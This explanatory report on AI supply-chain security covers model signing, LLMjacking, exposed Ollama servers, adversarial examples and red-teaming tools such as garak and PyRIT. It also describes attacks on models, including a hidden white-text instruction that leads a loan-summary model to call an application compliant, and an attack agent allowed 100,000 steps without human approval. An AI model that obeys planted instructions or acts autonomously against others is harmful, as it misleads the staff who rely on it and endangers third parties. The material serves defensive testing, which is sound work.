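A model artefact has many files, and signing each one separately would let an attacker mix files from different versions. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) covers them all with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

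1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the folder, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate signature file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the bank's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it received and compares the results with the list.

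Suppose someone changes one byte of the chat template on the way to the bank. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the bank's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7be1…40 | 7be1…40 |
| Configuration | 15fc…a8 | 15fc…a8 |
| Tokenizer | e20d…93 | e20d…93 |
| Chat template | c94a…6f | 03d7…b1 |

The last row doesn't match, so the bank's program rejects the whole model. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches the manifest. An extra file also counts as a mismatch. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure their copy has no added, missing or modified files before they verify it.

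A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that works when a publisher signs only some files, such as the weights, and leaves out templates and metadata. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable. The malicious Hugging Face models whose templates changed after upload show the risk of leaving templates unsigned.

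### Sigstore and short-lived keys

A private key that a company keeps for years can leak, as LiteLLM's permanent publishing credentials apparently did. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids permanent keys. The signer logs in, for example with a work email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The signer signs the manifest, then deletes the key. People verify the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they also need evidence of when it was signed, which comes from a timestamp or an entry in Sigstore's public log.

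The bank must specify whose signature it expects. For Granite models, IBM gives an email address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the login service that verifies it. If the bank accepted any valid Sigstore signature, it would also accept a model that an attacker had signed using a free email account.

*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security firm Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a serious flaw in Sigstore. The service accepted a public key that behaves like zero in Ed25519, one of the signature methods it supports. To check an Ed25519 signature, a program multiplies the public key by a number derived from the message. With this key the result is always zero, so the message doesn't affect the check and a single 64-byte signature is valid for every file.

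An attacker who stole one login token could use it to obtain a certificate and then keep signing new files long after the ten minutes were up. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw, but the bank is protected only once it updates its verification tools. Signing depends on public-key cryptography, so its algorithms need to be replaceable. This need is greater since Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some deployed cryptography on 5 December 2026 without naming the algorithms.

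### Build attestations and bills of materials

A signature covers the finished files but not how the publisher made them. To document that process, a build system can issue an attestation, a signed statement about an artefact. SLSA is a standard for such statements. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), SLSA build provenance records the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that built the package. For the bank's assistant, the equivalent would be the training code, the fine-tuning job and the hashes of the base model and tickets used in it.

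In the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition software, the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow, so they carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations didn't reveal the first releases as malicious, but they helped investigators work out how each release was published.

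A model's bill of materials lists its components, which can include the base model, training datasets and software packages. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were originally designed for ordinary software. CycloneDX now has a model card section for a model's datasets, intended uses and test results, while SPDX has separate sets of fields for AI systems and for datasets. Both formats can also record licences and hashes.

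In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the signing project's issue tracker, the developer ralphbean explains that signatures, SLSA provenance and bills of materials can all take the form of in-toto statements, a common format for signed claims about software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends letting a model's users decide which claims they require. The bank could then require a signature for every download, but a full training record only for its own models.

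### Who publishes these records?

NVIDIA reports that it has signed all of its own models in NGC since March 2025, but Sigstore's developers date this to July 2025 in *Cosign v3 is now available*. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* says that IBM signs every version of Granite 4.0 it publishes on Hugging Face, but IBM's instructions still call the feature experimental. Red Hat sells a signing product whose *Release Notes* list model signing as a "Technology Preview".

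Sources differ on whether Kaggle, Google's model hub, has finished adopting OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS is already integrated into Kaggle, while HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, describes Kaggle as still adopting it.

There seems to be no public count of models with an OMS signature, SLSA provenance or a bill of materials. The nearest figure for signatures covers commits, the individual changes that people upload to Hugging Face repositories, rather than models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits had a signature in 2023. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or one for every 6,800 commits. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them.

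Better tools alone may not increase signing. On Maven Central, a registry for Java packages that has required signatures since 2005, 97.1% of files had a signature in 2023. On Docker Hub, which has its own signing tool but doesn't require signatures, the figure was 1.0%. The gap is very wide, though a comparison of four registries can't prove that the requirement caused it. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest ever on a software supplier, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the four. Even on Maven Central, about a quarter of the signatures were invalid, almost always because of a problem with the key, such as expiry.

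SLSA has also spread mainly in ordinary software. Nesbitt reports that npm, the JavaScript registry, now generates build provenance by default for projects that publish without permanent credentials. PyPI's usual attestation identifies the account or workflow that uploaded a file, but not the build that produced it.

### When the signed file is not the one people run

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. The copy's weights have been rounded to fewer digits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A volunteer who converts a model to the GGUF file format can sign the quantised file, but the signature doesn't show that the file is a faithful copy of the original.

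The bank could check by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, if it knew exactly how the volunteer had done it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for this information in 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but no file or description gave the full build environment (the software version, compiler settings and processor type), and the GGUF format has no field for it.

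Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. With only the published information, one file matched. After they added two missing details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor. The missing details were the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model and whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation. The merged operation rounds once instead of twice, and this tiny difference can change the scale the converter picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

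A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the file. In a separate test, turning off the merged operation produced identical files on both processor types for all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem easily. It is simpler for the bank to download the signed original, quantise it in-house and sign the result.

### Three attacks on the bank

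Signatures are best at catching an intruder who can write to the cloud storage behind the registry and replaces the approved weights. For this to work, the servers must verify the model every time they load it and refuse any model without a signature. Otherwise the intruder can replace the weights after the check or delete the signature. The intruder must also be unable to sign as the bank, so the training job shouldn't have access to the release key.

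The intruder could still put back last year's model, whose signature is genuine, to revive a flaw the bank has since fixed. The servers should therefore also check that the manifest's hash belongs to the currently approved version.

**A malicious publisher.** The person behind the poisoned GGUF models could have signed both the clean first version and the harmful update. Both signatures would have been valid, but they would have identified an account that nobody had a reason to trust. If the bank had reviewed the first version and stored its hash, checking against that hash would have blocked the update, while a rule that accepted anything from the same signer would have let it in.

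Signatures are more useful against impersonators. The repository that imitated OpenAI could not have carried OpenAI's signature. But users would notice the missing signature only if they knew to check for one and OpenAI normally signed its models.

The fraudster poisons the dataset by submitting tickets through the support form. The bank hashes the tickets, trains the new assistant on them and signs it. Every record is accurate, but the assistant still gives out the fraudster's phone number. Once somebody discovers the fraud, the bank can use the records, including any versioned dataset, to find and withdraw the versions of the assistant trained on those tickets.

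### Does anyone read the inventories?

Critics object that bills of materials don't stop attacks. Bisi (2026) largely agrees in *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?*, and blames teams that abandon the lists after signing them. (SBOM stands for software bill of materials.)

Model descriptions are also often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named any training datasets. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the bank usually can't tell from these descriptions whether its base model was trained on it.

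The bank has more control over its own lists. Bisi recommends keeping one copy with the artefact, for checks at deployment, and another in a searchable inventory that a program rescans automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that read a model's CycloneDX file before deployment and rejected the model because of its licence, even though the signature was valid. A similar rule could block any model whose file lists a dataset known to be poisoned.

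Bisi's main reply to the critics is that the lists are useful after an incident. GUAC, an open-source tool that Nesbitt recommends, combines bills of materials and attestations into a graph that staff can search when someone announces a vulnerability. The transformers flaw that let a settings file run code affected only machines with a particular combination of packages. A complete inventory would let the bank find those machines in one search, without waiting for the late catalogue entry that its vulnerability scanner needed.

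A team with one assistant could do this search by hand, but a company with hundreds of models could not. The bank would also have to save a new list of packages every time a job ran. Otherwise it would miss a job that installed one of the malicious LiteLLM packages in the morning and replaced it with a clean version by the evening.

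## How are inference endpoints hijacked, and what stops it?

A valid signature doesn't control who uses a model once it is running. Attackers can steal access to the bank's own inference endpoint or to the commercial models it rents, such as the one that grades the assistant's answers during fine-tuning. A stolen key is worth money because the provider charges for every request.

Researchers documented the first cases of LLMjacking in mid-2024, according to Sysdig, the cloud-security firm that coined the word. At first attackers used only models the victim had already enabled. CyberInsider reports that they then began enabling models themselves, and that on 11 July 2024 they sent Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, more than 85,000 requests, or about one a second. In a case Google described in November 2026, the rate was about 17 a second.

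### Stolen keys and cloud credentials

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. Attackers get keys by phishing, searching published source code, or copying them from web page code that runs in visitors' browsers, as The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) explains.

More often, the intruders in Google's cases started with a stolen cloud credential. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on attacks investigated that year by Mandiant, the company's incident-response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of these attacks, the intruders ran up the bill on model services that the victim had never activated and that they had turned on themselves. The bank could therefore suffer LLMjacking even if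 it uses no commercial model, because an ordinary cloud account may be enough.

Attackers sometimes got past a second login factor. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake portal for joining a community of language-model users. The page told visitors to open the real model service, copy a block of data from it and paste it into a form. The block contained an active access token, which proves that somebody has already logged in, so the group needed neither the password nor the second factor. Other intruders bypassed the second factor by using employees' stolen credentials to create new access keys.

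### Servers left open

An attacker doesn't need a key to use a server that has no authentication. The inference engine Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default, but SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* notes that changing one setting opens it to the internet. Ollama also ships without authentication, and its maintainers don't plan to add any, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). If a developer at the bank changes the setting to reach a test model from home, anyone else on the internet can reach it too.

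News reports often put the number of exposed Ollama servers at 175,000 or 300,000. SentinelOne, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, got the first figure by counting the different hosts they saw over 293 days. Of those hosts, 36% appeared only once. Home connections often change address, so one computer may be counted several times. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations.

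Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes an earlier one-day scan that found 21,100 hosts. Many of those on Amazon's network ran dozens of unrelated services, which suggests that they were honeypots. Removing every host with more than 45 services left about 10,600. Censys sent each of these two harmless questions, and 1,500 responded to at least one, though some of the others may have been slow.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
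|---|---|---|
| Censys, September 2025 | Hosts on one day | 21,100 |
| Censys, same scan | After removing likely honeypots | 10,600 |
| Censys, same scan | Hosts that answered a question | 1,500 |
| SentinelOne | Every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelOne | Persistent core | 23,000 |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | Servers without authentication | 12,269 |

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by a researcher who writes as insecurestack, reports about 25,000 open servers, 7,600 of them in the European Union. The figure of 300,000 is an estimate from Cyera's May 2026 security advisory, *Bleeding Llama*. If Cyera and LeakIX had counted the same thing, the number of open servers would have grown more than twentyfold in three months, which is hard to believe. A range of 10,000 to 25,000 at any one time fits the scans better. None of these figures measures how many servers attackers have used.

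### Flaws in serving software

Cyera's advisory describes CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in the part of Ollama that loads GGUF model files. A crafted file makes the loader read past the end of a buffer, and the attacker receives whatever was stored in the memory beyond it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* lists prompts, messages, API keys and tokens among the data that could leak. The attack takes three requests and doesn't require a login.

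Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, released on 25 February 2026. The release notes did not mark it as a security update, and the flaw got its catalogue number only on 28 April, according to NewMaxx (2026). Operators who relied on a vulnerability scanner therefore had no warning for about nine weeks, much as with the transformers flaw. If the bank ran an older version on a reachable server, it should also replace every key that the server held, because updating doesn't secure keys that have already leaked.

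NewMaxx also describes two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249. The updater's signature check did nothing, and a second error let an update place files outside the intended folder. Together, the flaws let an attacker install persistent code that ran silently. They matter more for developers' laptops than for the bank's servers.

Attackers also look for flaws in routing software, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). A router such as LiteLLM usually holds keys for every model service it connects to, so an intruder who breaks into it can take them all.

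### The trade in stolen access

Google found that some groups specialise in breaking into companies, while others run what it calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and resell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of these services, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250.

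An attacker who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second. The victim was left with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 a call. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a $2 call would use 200,000 tokens, more text than most novels contain. Coding agents that resend a whole project with every request could use that many, but it is high for an average.

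The bill may have built up over more than those eight hours. Elsewhere in the same research, Google puts the worst daily charges at "exceeding $100,000" and describes totals of $1 million as cumulative. It would surely have highlighted a loss of nearly $1 million in one working day. If the charges built up over a longer period, the average call cost less than $2.

Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. This is reasonable, since it would take nearly 17,000 monthly payments of $60 to cover this one victim's bill. But a low price alone doesn't prove theft. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a wider resale market that also uses accounts registered in bulk.

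In another of Google's cases, the attacker registered a domain name that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines and sent the traffic through it to a resale operation called newapi.pro. An analyst who glanced at the logs might have mistaken the traffic for the company's own.

### Other uses of a hijacked model

Some attackers use the hijacked model themselves. In October 2026 the security firm Symantec described instructions for an AI agent that looks for exposed models and uses them to plan attacks on other people. The agent's operators had sent the instructions to a Symantec honeypot, which they mistook for a real model. The instructions included about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, stealing databases and controlling botnets, according to Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

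The agent's instructions allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval, but the honeypot never ran the tools. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second request reached the honeypot a day later with a hidden script for mining cryptocurrency, apparently meant for camera servers. The two requests show what the operators wanted to do, but not how often it worked.

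Using a stranger's model saves attackers money, hides their identity and avoids the bans a commercial provider would impose. Sysdig adds that an open self-hosted server has no quota and generates no invoice for its owner. With no unexpected bill for finance staff to question, the bank would have to detect the hijacking from slower replies or busier processors.

An intruder may care more about what the model can access. Ollama's management functions let anyone who can call them copy, delete or download models, so a stranger could take the weights that the bank fine-tuned on its support tickets. Lenhard also saw attempts to replace a server's model with another. If that worked on the bank's server, the hijacking would become manipulation, because customers would receive the attacker's answers from the bank's own address.

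Many models can also use tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to files, databases and other programs. Nearly half of the hosts that SentinelOne observed advertised some ability to call tools. An open MCP server could give an attacker direct access to internal data. Stolen cloud credentials can do the same. The Hacker News describes intruders who copied private source code, searched databases for more passwords and emptied the stores where companies keep their secrets. For the bank, such a break-in could cost far more than the stolen computing power.

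### Why sessions on decoys do not count victims

Much of the evidence on open servers comes from honeypots. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces part of this activity to silver.inc, a shop that offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. Scanners looked for open servers. Two to eight hours later on average, machines tied to the shop tested those servers by trying placeholder keys such as "sk-test" and checking the quality of the answers.

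One honeypot recorded all 35,000 sessions. In the fuller version of their report, Cohen and Fogel say it ran for 40 days, although their average of 972 sessions a day implies 36. The sessions also came from several attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, and Pillar found no confirmed link between that campaign and silver.inc. The total therefore doesn't measure the size of the silver.inc operation or the number of companies harmed.

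In an experiment, Lenhard's company Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, ran 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and vLLM. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked which models were available or whether the server was running. Only about 6% of the addresses sent any request for a model to generate something. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times.

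Even a visitor who uses the decoy's model may be closer to a victim than an attacker. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a repost of a SANS Internet Storm Center diary, describes a honeypot that somebody had added to a list of "free" models. The honeypot then received a real user's coding session, including file contents and command history.

The first malicious request reached Vectoral's honeypots within five hours, so a developer who opens a test server for one afternoon should assume that attackers will find it.

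### Six controls and what they cost

The controls below are listed roughly from most to least effective for a bank that runs its own model. A company that only rents models should start with keys and spending caps, because its provider already requires authentication.

Requiring authentication on every model server shuts out people who are only looking for open ones. Ollama needs a separate program in front of it to check each caller's credential. The bank should check that no placeholder key still works, since silver.inc's testers tried those. Customers don't need their own keys, because the bank's web server can hold a key and call the model for them. Staff lose a few seconds at each login, and developers have to add credentials to every script. Authentication doesn't stop someone who has already stolen a key.

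With private networking, the model server accepts connections only from the bank's own systems. This would have kept outsiders from sending the three requests that exploited the Ollama flaw, even before a fix existed. It also limits the harm when someone forgets to turn on authentication. Staff who work from home then need a secure connection to the bank's network, and outside contractors may need special arrangements. Private networking can't protect a rented model in the same way, because that model runs on the provider's network. Some providers do let customers restrict a key to known addresses.

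Short-lived, scoped keys reduce what a thief can do. A scoped key works only for a named model or task, so a key for the small model that grades answers can't run the provider's most expensive one. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in old source code. But at the rate in Google's worst case, an hour is long enough to spend $125,000. Some intruders also stole credentials that could create new keys, and expiry doesn't stop them. Expiry can also break legitimate jobs, such as a long overnight run that fails because a program did not renew its key.

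Quotas and hard spending caps limit the loss no matter what the attacker has stolen. The table shows how different limits would affect an attack of 500,000 calls at $2 each, spread evenly over eight hours.

| Limit | Calls that succeed | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Five calls a second | 144,000 | $288,000 |
| One call a second | 28,800 | $57,600 |
| Daily cap of $5,000 | 2,500 | $5,000 |
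| The same cap, enforced 15 minutes late | 18,125 | $36,250 |

The attacker would reach the $5,000 cap in under two and a half minutes. A rate limit saves less, because the charges continue for as long as the attack does. It also doesn't account for the length of each call, so a token limit would be better. The figure in the fourth row is correct only if the provider stops requests as soon as the account reaches the cap. Some budget settings only send a warning, and billing figures may arrive late, so the bank should test what happens when it reaches the cap.

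A spending cap can cause an outage. If a busy day uses up the budget, the assistant stops answering customers, and an attacker who can spend the bank's money can cause this deliberately. The bank should give the live assistant its own budget, well above normal use, and set much lower caps for experiments. It can set the quota to zero for model services it doesn't use, as long as the credentials in daily use can't raise it again.

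Patching removes known flaws in serving software but doesn't correct insecure settings. In the case Sysdig described, the attacker didn't need a software flaw because the Ollama server had no authentication. Updates also take time, because staff have to test each version and may have to restart the service. The Ollama fix shows why the bank should not limit itself to updates labelled as security fixes.

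Alerts come last because they stop nothing until someone reacts. At the rate in the table, every 15 minutes of delay costs about $31,000. Useful signs include calls to a model the company has never used, activity in a new cloud region and a login from a country where the company has no staff. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, quotes an engineer at the security firm ESET who points out that cloud platforms warn about unusual spending only if the customer has set up alerts. The engineer also wants security staff to see the billing data, which often goes only to finance.

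Attackers have found ways around simple thresholds. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger an alert. Another intruder created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill grow, so the bank should measure spending across the whole organisation as well as per account. Sensitive alerts will interrupt staff over harmless events, such as a colleague travelling or a team trying a new model. An alert on the first use of an unapproved model should still be worth having, because at most companies that doesn't happen every day.

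## How are deployed models manipulated through their inputs, and how is this tested?

Controls on keys and networks don't stop an authorized customer from sending a model a harmful input. An attacker can manipulate a classifier by adjusting numbers in its input, or a language model by writing text.

### Small changes that add up

Adversarial examples rely on slight changes to an input. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the bank uses one to check card payments and blocks any payment that scores above zero. The numbers below are invented, and each feature ranges from 0 to 1.

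| Feature | Weight | Original payment | Altered payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Age of the account | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Distance from home | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Past purchases at the shop | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | **0.3** | **−0.2** |

The fraudster lowers each feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 times the absolute value of the weight. These absolute values sum to 5, so the score falls by 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2, and the payment goes through. The effects of random changes would have tended to cancel out.

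Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this gets easier as the number of features grows. If a photo is stored as 100,000 numbers and the weights average 0.01 in size, their sizes sum to 1,000. Changing each number by only 0.0005, which nobody would see, then lowers the score by the same 0.5.

A neural network has no single list of weights to read the worst direction from. Goodfellow and his co-authors' fast gradient sign method finds a direction for each input instead:

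*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original input, *y* the correct answer and *θ* the model's weights. *J* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The gradient, ∇ₓ*J*, shows how a slight increase in each feature would change the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, and *ε* sets how much each feature changes. For the linear classifier, the formula produces exactly the changes in the table.

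The team tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.25. People can still read the altered images because nearly every pixel starts out black or white. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The bank therefore couldn't catch these attacks by sending only the low-confidence cases to a human.

Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation, as networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack works whether or not the explanation is correct, but the table is a better guide to simple classifiers than to deep networks.

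To compute the gradient, an attacker needs the model's weights or a substitute model similar enough that the attack also works on the original. Attackers also can't change every feature. A fraudster can choose a smaller payment amount but can't make an account older. If the fraudster controlled only the amount, the same step of 0.1 would leave the score at 0.1, and the bank would still block the payment. A realistic test changes only the features that a customer controls.

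The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. In the digit experiment, it cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model's average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%. Training on random noise hardly helped. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same one-step method to alter the training and test images, so the result is weak evidence of protection against stronger attacks.

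### Why language models can't separate instructions from data

Suppose the bank's loan officers use a language model to summarise applications. An applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the model to describe the application as meeting every requirement. The officer can't see the line, but the model receives it and may follow the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the model will read it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat.

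Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

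A language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions, the officer's request and the loan application as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the token most likely to come next. Developers can mark the application as data, or train the model to give their instructions priority. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the application. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in a chat template, but has to tamper with a file first.

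David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program with more authority than the person who tricks it into acting. Other confused deputies can be fixed, but he argues that a language model will always be vulnerable to such tricks, so designers should plan for some attacks to succeed. The harm depends on what the model can access. A summary altered by prompt injection might mislead one loan officer, but a model that can also make payments might send the applicant money.

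### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction, or model stealing, requires only queries, and each one may look ordinary. If the bank's payment classifier returned exact scores, an attacker could submit five well-chosen payments and solve five equations to find its four weights and any added constant. Returning only "approved" or "blocked" would make this much slower.

Extracting a language model is less exact. The attacker collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Patel and colleagues mention an allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model partly by querying OpenAI's models without permission. Rate limits make extraction harder, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

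### Tools for testing classifiers

In May 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a command-line tool that automated attacks on AI systems. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) compared it with Metasploit, a standard tool for testing ordinary networks. Counterfit is mainly of historical interest now, as an early attempt to give security staff a familiar way to attack models.

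The main tool for classifiers is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists four types of threat: evasion (which includes adversarial examples), poisoning, extraction and inference. In an inference attack, an attacker uses a model to learn about its training data.

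To test the payment classifier, a tester first wraps it in ART's standard interface and loads, say, 1,000 labelled payments that the bank kept out of training. The tester picks an attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, and a step size. ART generates the altered payments, and the tester compares the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals.

Repeating this with several step sizes shows how quickly accuracy falls. If the classifier withstands the one-step attack, the tester should move on to attacks that take many small steps, because a defence can block the simplest method without blocking the others.

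It is unclear how actively developers still maintain ART. In June 2026, the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on the download tracker pepy.tech listed 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, as the latest version. The library still had about 27,700 downloads a month. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in versions up to 1.20.1. When ART tests a model through Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines, it loads the model file without enabling PyTorch's restricted loader, so a malicious file can run code.

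That loader is now the default, so the flaw should matter mainly with PyTorch versions before 2.6. Even so, the bank should run ART on an isolated machine and check for a newer release first.

### Tools for testing language models

Two open-source tools dominate this kind of testing, and both are in active development. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* offers more than 190 probes, sets of prompts designed to make a model fail in a particular way. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, dates version 0.14.0 to February 2026, and PyPI had version 0.18.0 by 5 December.

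A garak run on the bank's assistant has four steps:

1. The tester gives garak the assistant's address and a key, and selects probes, such as those for prompt injection.
2. garak sends each prompt several times, five by default, because a language model can give a different answer each time.
3. A detector checks each answer for the failure that the probe is meant to cause.
4. garak prints a pass count for each probe and saves the successful attacks in a separate "hit log".

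A result of 840/840 means that all 840 answers seemed acceptable. With the default setting, they came from only 168 prompts. In an example from NVIDIA, a newer model did much worse than an older one on probes that hide instructions in an encoding, probably because a model has to be able to decode the text before it can obey it. The bank should therefore repeat its tests after an upgrade, even if the new model is better at everything else.

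Microsoft's *PyRIT* is better suited to conversations of several turns. It includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework for building custom tests. A developer's page of notes, idvorkin-ai-tools, recommends starting with single messages to check that the connection works. The tester can then add an attacking model that writes each new message in response to the assistant's last answer, and a scorer that checks whether the attack has succeeded.

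PyPI had version 1.2.1 of PyRIT on 4 December 2026. The project's old repository, Azure/PyRIT, was archived in March 2026, and development continues at microsoft/PyRIT. Anyone who finds only the old repository could easily conclude that the project has been abandoned.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT tests agents against attacks such as tool misuse and poisoned memory. Microsoft, which developed PyRIT, told SecurityWeek that the tool doesn't replace manual red teaming, in which people play the attacker. Someone who knows the bank will think of attacks that no general tool includes, such as persuading the assistant that a card has already been reported lost.

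These tools need the same precautions as any other package. The PyPI releases of garak 0.18.0 and PyRIT 1.2.1 have no provenance record, and their maintainers uploaded them without Trusted Publishers. The bank should pin the versions and give the tools a key with a low spending cap. If the assistant can make payments or send emails, the tester should connect it to harmless stand-ins for those services so that a successful test attack has no real effects.

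### How to read the results

An attack that rarely works can still be a serious problem, because an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The same formula shows that a test may prove little even if every attempt fails. The last column below gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after such a test. At that rate, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

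| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

For 30 or more tries, 3 divided by the number of tries is close to the value in the last column. A team that sees no success in 300 tries can't rule out a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 459 messages has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

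If garak sends 60 prompts five times each, the tester gets 300 answers, but they aren't independent, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the model reacts the same way to a prompt every time, the test amounts to only 60 independent tries, and the highest plausible rate is 4.9%. To learn about more attacks, the tester should add different prompts rather than more repetitions.

An average can also hide a reliable attack. If a model passes 835 of 840 attempts, the failure rate is only 0.6%, but all five failures may have come from one prompt that works every time, and a real attacker would use that prompt. Testers can check this in the hit log. A person should also read a sample of the answers, since a detector can flag a harmless reply or miss a harmful one.

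According to AppSec Santa, garak has calculated confidence intervals for its attack success rates since version 0.14.1. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. When an attack has never succeeded, the table is a better guide than a simple bootstrap, because every new sample would also contain no successes.

Finally, the tester needs to know how well the model resists attacks without the defence. In a 2026 experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a standard attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any filter added to that model would have appeared highly effective.

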